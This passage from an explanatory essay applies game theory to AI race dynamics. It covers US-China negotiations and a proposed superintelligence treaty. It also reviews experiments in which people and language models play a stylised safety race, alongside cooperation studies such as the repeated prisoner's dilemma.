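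In the example above, sharing could remove the laggard's reason to attack. Suppose the leader shares enough to keep the laggard's chance of winning next year at 30 percent instead of 10. The leader could then secure only 5.6 by fighting, so it can credibly promise the laggard up to 4.4, worth 3.96 today. Adding up to 1 this year brings the offer to as much as 4.96, more than the 4 the laggard would get by attacking.

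Stafford and Trager find that pacts to avoid a race don't require perfect monitoring. But when the rewards from technological preeminence are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. This is probably because a laggard close behind still has a good enough chance of winning to keep racing, while a leader far ahead doesn't feel threatened enough to share anything. If so, a growing lead could first make a pact possible and later destroy it.

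Some concessions are themselves sources of power, such as the Golan Heights, the strategic high ground that Israel captured in 1967. Powell shows that a state can make a long series of such concessions without war if each shifts the balance of power only slightly. Fighting becomes certain only when a single concession shifts the odds sharply, by at least 25 points in his example. A leader in AI would therefore do better to share research in small steps than to hand over a system that could transform its rival's position at once.

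The closest current proposal to this is "chips for safety", in which the United States would relax export controls on advanced AI chips in return for Chinese commitments on safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, argues that Washington should reject any such deal, as it did in 2024. Chips are also a poor fit for Stafford and Trager's bargain, because chips used to serve customers can also train the systems China would be promising not to build.

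### A treaty on superintelligence

A halt would deal with a growing lead more directly, by stopping it from growing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if developers build it with today's methods. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 computing operations and monitors those above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, used about four times as many operations as the ban would allow. The coalition would also ban research towards superintelligence, since better algorithms could raise capability without more computing.

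The coalition would enforce these limits with export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, by disrupting the development of superintelligence. These threats seem most credible against a smaller country that refuses to join. The coalition could cut off such a country's chips with little harm to itself, whereas sabotage inside the United States or China could start a war. Between the two leading powers, the main deterrent would still be a return to racing, which would endanger both.

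Scher and colleagues expect the limits on training runs to change over time, because better algorithms make a run of any given size more capable. A council would set the limits, with the United States and China as its first members, and the proposal keeps it small so that it can act quickly. But each change would reopen the bargaining, and because the halt could last decades, Fearon's account implies that each side would have reason to hold out for better terms.

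The first round would be especially hard for the United States, which would give up its lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They accept that the political will for a treaty doesn't yet exist, and suggest building up to a treaty in stages.

### What has been negotiated

The first official US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. The Carnegie Endowment explains that the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted export controls lifted.

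The two governments returned to the subject in 2026. After President Trump visited Beijing in May, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that he and President Xi had agreed to hold talks. In September they created a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official announcements, which differ even on the dialogue's name. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and the Chinese government calls it the "AI Dialogue".

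Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the trip, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control, and a direct channel for serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He also said that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions autonomously, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither commitment limits how fast anyone develops AI.

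The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that on the same day, Trump told other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Three days earlier, his administration had tightened its chip export rules. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because Chinese companies had been able to use such chips through data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

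Inside the United States, the main agreement is the September White House accord on internal controls and external auditors. Compared with what the models call for, the accord and the dialogue look like this:

| | White House accord | US-China dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on speed or capability | None | None |
| Way to discover a breach | External auditors | A channel through which each side reports its own incidents |
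| Penalty for a breach | None | None announced |
| Chances to revise the terms | Follow-up meeting in December | Regular exchanges and leaders' summits |
| Something for the side falling behind | None | None, and tighter chip controls |

Fearon's model predicts agreements like these. When states doubt they could enforce a deal, he expects them to discuss how to make monitoring feasible, sign vague or framework agreements, or not bargain at all. The auditors and the incident channel could be early steps towards monitoring. But a simpler explanation is that Washington doesn't want a limit on any terms. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen fit that explanation, though a government holding out for a better deal might say the same thing in public.

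The most serious problem for Powell's argument is that nothing compensates a side that falls behind. Chip controls are meant to preserve the American lead, and if they widen it quickly, China will have less reason to trust any promise about later terms. Trump has suggested letting China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. That might slow the growth of the American lead, but he hasn't tied the offer to any restraint by China.

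The two governments' trade talks show that they can keep renegotiating under the right conditions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that their earlier meetings extended a trade truce until 10 January 2027, and that the leaders were expected to meet again in Miami in December. Each government can see the other's tariffs as soon as they take effect, and can survive the cost of responding with its own. Neither can yet do the same when the other speeds up its AI research.

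## What people and language models do in race experiments

Most of the models so far assume that players calculate well and expect their rivals to do the same. Companies and governments may not behave like that, and they make too few of their decisions in public for researchers to check. But researchers can pay people to play the same kinds of game and record their choices.

### A race between two strangers

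Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran an AI race with human players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people through the online research platform Prolific, and 340 finished. Each participant played a company racing against a stranger's. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe, which moved their company forward 1 step, and Unsafe, which moved it 1.5. They earned the same small payoffs per round as in the model of Han and colleagues, so Unsafe always paid more in the short run. After each round, they saw each other's move, progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

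A race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round, it had a 20 percent chance of ending, so the average length was nine rounds. The company that had gone furthest won a prize of 100 units, and companies that tied split it. The winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. The loser always kept its earnings from the rounds.

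Two players who are always safe each expect 50 + 9 × 1 = 59, and two who are always unsafe each expect 50 + 9 × 2 = 68, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. This is the source of the 13 percent threshold mentioned earlier, above which joint safety pays better. Domingos and Han's formulas give these expected earnings for the three treatments:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against an always-Safe rival | Always Safe against an always-Unsafe rival |
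|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

If players could only pick one of these two plans, the race would be a coordination game when the maximum risk is 60 or 90 percent, since each plan is the best reply to itself. But players can also change course between rounds, which makes it easy to exploit a rival that is safe whatever happens. A player that is unsafe in the first of nine rounds and safe in the other eight beats such a rival by half a step. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, the player's chance of a setback is only 10 percent, and its expected payoff is about 99.

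### How people played

Participants chose Unsafe in about 64 percent of their moves when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and in about 56 percent when it was 60 or 90 percent. The data did not support either prediction that Domingos and Han made before the experiment: that people would be safer at 90 percent than at 60, and that a person's attitude to risk would affect how often they chose Unsafe.

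Even the difference between the 10 percent group and the others is uncertain. Domingos and Han added that group later, after seeing that people didn't behave as their model predicted. About 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other two groups. When they controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

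Players in the evolutionary model tend to copy strategies that earn more. With its standard settings, the model predicts unsafe play 99 percent of the time when the maximum risk is 10 percent, 98 percent when it is 60 percent, and only 2 percent when it is 90 percent. People's unsafe play did not drop nearly this sharply. The model fits their choices best when its players copy successful strategies only weakly and often try a strategy at random.

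The predicted switch at 90 percent also depends on the risk being private. Suppose one player is always unsafe, and the other starts safe and then copies it. The copier finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 units for certain, while the winner expects only 11.8 because it will probably lose everything. If the disaster were shared, finishing second would not protect the copier.

People responded to each other's choices. In one regression, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. In another analysis, which allowed some pairs to be more unsafe than others throughout, the odds were only about a third higher after a rival's unsafe move, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

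The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. After a round in which both players were safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe move. This association was barely significant in one version of the regression (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After making an unsafe move, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to make another. Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against interpreting either as causal.

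### What two pounds can show

The prize of 100 units was worth £2, and two players who always played safe would have earned about £1.18 each from the race. At worst, a player would earn nothing from it but still receive a fixed payment of £2. A company that causes a disaster could lose everything it owns, so its executives may be more careful than someone gambling with a small bonus. But most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on other people, which could make executives less careful than the participants, who bore the whole loss.

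The private risk matters more than the small stakes. Players couldn't be hurt by a rival's carelessness or make a rival safer by slowing down, so the experiment can't test Fudenberg and Koh's argument that shared danger makes rivals pace themselves. It is more relevant to whether players adjust to each other at all. When players copy each other, a safe move makes a safe reply more likely, but one player's recklessness can also spread.

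### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Phu-Hoa Pham and colleagues had large language models play the same race and compared them with the human participants. The main comparison included seven models, each playing against itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The human share was 56 percent.

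Models also differed in how they responded to danger. For five of them, Pham and colleagues report the share of unsafe moves at each level of maximum risk:

| Player | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |

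The choices of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 changed most with risk. It chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. This pattern earns two identical players the most. At the lowest risk, each earns 61 if both are always unsafe and 59 if both are always safe. At the highest risk, always being unsafe earns each of them only 7. The model played against itself, so this doesn't show how it would treat a different rival.

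A language model can make unsafe moves about as often as people do and still play differently. In the early rounds, 54 percent of GPT-5.4-nano's moves were unsafe, close to the human figure. But when Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each player's next move, the rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to people on this measure, at 51 percent, though it made unsafe moves much less often. People also varied far more from one another than copies of the same model did. An algorithm sorted play in the early rounds into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

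A few words in the prompt could affect how models played more than the rules of the race did. Pham and colleagues gave some models a description of their company's executive, ranging from very cautious to very fond of risk. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Domingos and Han measured people's appetite for risk before the race and found that it had almost no relation to how they played.

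It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time. But it correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time, and the expected payoff only 17 percent of the time. They didn't report results of this test for the seven models in the main comparison, so a model that looked cautious may have misjudged its position.

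### Larger races

Han and colleagues' model predicts that careless behaviour spreads more easily when more developers compete. Pham and colleagues ran two of the language models in races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano was unsafe in 16, 27 and 22 percent of its moves respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84, 87 and 84 percent, so neither rate rose steadily with the number of players. These results don't isolate the effect of competition, because changing the number of players also changed the payoffs and the length of the prompt, and there was no matching two-player condition.

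GPT-5-nano showed something like the falling-behind effect. When the prompt didn't describe its executive, it chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, 30 percent when it was in the middle and 33 percent when it was last. When the prompt described a risk-loving executive, the order reversed, and leaders chose Unsafe most often, 63 percent of the time. Pham and colleagues suspect that this is partly due to selection, because a player that often chooses Unsafe tends to become the leader.

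### Why experience matters

Participants in the race experiment with people played the race only once, which may be why the level of risk made so little difference. Similar evidence comes from prisoner's dilemma experiments in which the same people played many games. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and about 157,000 choices. In these experiments, two people play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. After each round, the game continues with a fixed probability, which serves as the discount factor. When the game ends, each person starts a new one with someone else.

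For a dilemma with a moderate temptation to cheat, their estimates of how many people cooperate in the first round are:

| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| About 90% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

In their first game, people cooperate about half the time and pay little attention to how long the game will last. With practice, they behave much more as the theory of repeated games predicts. Players in a race to AGI can't practice it repeatedly, so the first-game results may be the best guide to how they would behave. However, companies have advisers and more time to think than people in experiments, which might make up for some of the missing practice.

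### When people cooperate

The folk theorem doesn't determine which of many equilibria players will reach, but the experiments narrow this down. By the fifteenth game, 53 percent of people cooperated in the first round when cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 17 percent when it couldn't. Some versions of the game produced almost no cooperation even when it could be an equilibrium.

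Dal Bó and Fréchette find that people also need to be able to afford being wrong about their partner. Suppose a developer in the race game from the first section thinks its rival will either follow a grim trigger or always race. Pacing is worthwhile only if the developer is confident enough that it faces a grim trigger. Their formula gives the confidence required, first with the original payoff of 0 for pacing alone and then with a payoff of −8:

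| Discount factor | Pacing alone pays 0 | Pacing alone pays −8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 14% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 36% |

The grim trigger is an equilibrium at the same discount factors in both columns, 0.5 or higher, because what a lone pacer gets doesn't affect the threshold. That payoff does affect behaviour. In the experiments, cooperation was usually rare when the required confidence was above 50 percent, and became common only when it was well below that. If losing an AI race would be a disaster for the loser, restraint may therefore fail even when the threat of retaliation would be strong enough to sustain it.

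### Restraint before a known end

Backward induction predicts that nobody will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared such games with games of the same expected length that ended at random, and found that people cooperated significantly more in the random ones. But people still cooperate early on when they know which round is last.

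Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had people play up to 30 games of either four or eight rounds, with a new partner for each game. In the version most favourable to cooperation, which had eight rounds and a small temptation to cheat, first-round cooperation rose to nearly 90 percent and had not begun to fall by the thirtieth game. Cooperation in the last round fell as people gained experience, and the decline then spread slowly to earlier rounds.

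Most participants learned to cooperate up to a certain round and cheat from then on. With practice they started cheating earlier, as backward induction implies, but it took them many games to shift by even a few rounds. In the version least favourable to cooperation, with four rounds and a large temptation to cheat, first-round cooperation fell from the start of the experiment.

Embrey and colleagues also adapted the measure of required confidence to games with a known end. A hard game with eight rounds and an easy one with four both required about 40 percent confidence, and cooperation rates in both began at roughly 40 to 60 percent. Longer games therefore increased cooperation mainly by making it more valuable. Under the same formula, the ten-round race from the earlier section on decisive prizes requires only 6 percent confidence, so real players would probably begin by pacing, although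 in theory they would race from the first round.

This suggests that a known date for AGI would weaken restraint less than backward induction implies, at least in the years before it. However, the last round of these experiments was worth no more than any other. If the final round of an AI race brings a decisive prize, the temptation to cheat early would be much greater, and nobody has repeated such a race often enough to learn how early the cheating would start.

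### A danger that everyone shares

In 2012, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg published an experiment about avoiding a shared catastrophe, although they had climate change in mind rather than AI. Members of a group could each give up money to keep the group from crossing a threshold, and everyone suffered a large loss if it did. Most groups avoided the loss when people knew exactly where the threshold was, but cooperation collapsed when they knew only the range in which it lay. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

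Suppose a player can save 10 by contributing ten units less than its share, and a catastrophe would cost it 15. If everyone knows the threshold and the others have given just enough, contributing less makes the catastrophe certain, so the player pays its share. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of 100 units, contributing ten units less raises the chance of catastrophe by only 10 percentage points. Each player then has a reason to give less, because it saves 10 and loses only 1.5 on average. In this example, players have a reason to pay their full share only if the range is narrower than 15 units. Barrett and Dannenberg later confirmed the general pattern. Groups often avoided catastrophe when the range was narrow and almost never did when it was wide.

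In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, both firms know where the safety threshold lies, while real AI developers disagree about whether they have already crossed it. The climate experiments suggest that research locating the threshold more precisely could encourage restraint more than research showing that a catastrophe would be worse than people thought. But Barrett and Dannenberg's participants committed their money only once and could not respond to what others actually gave. Developers who can see and respond to each other's progress may not need to know the threshold as exactly.
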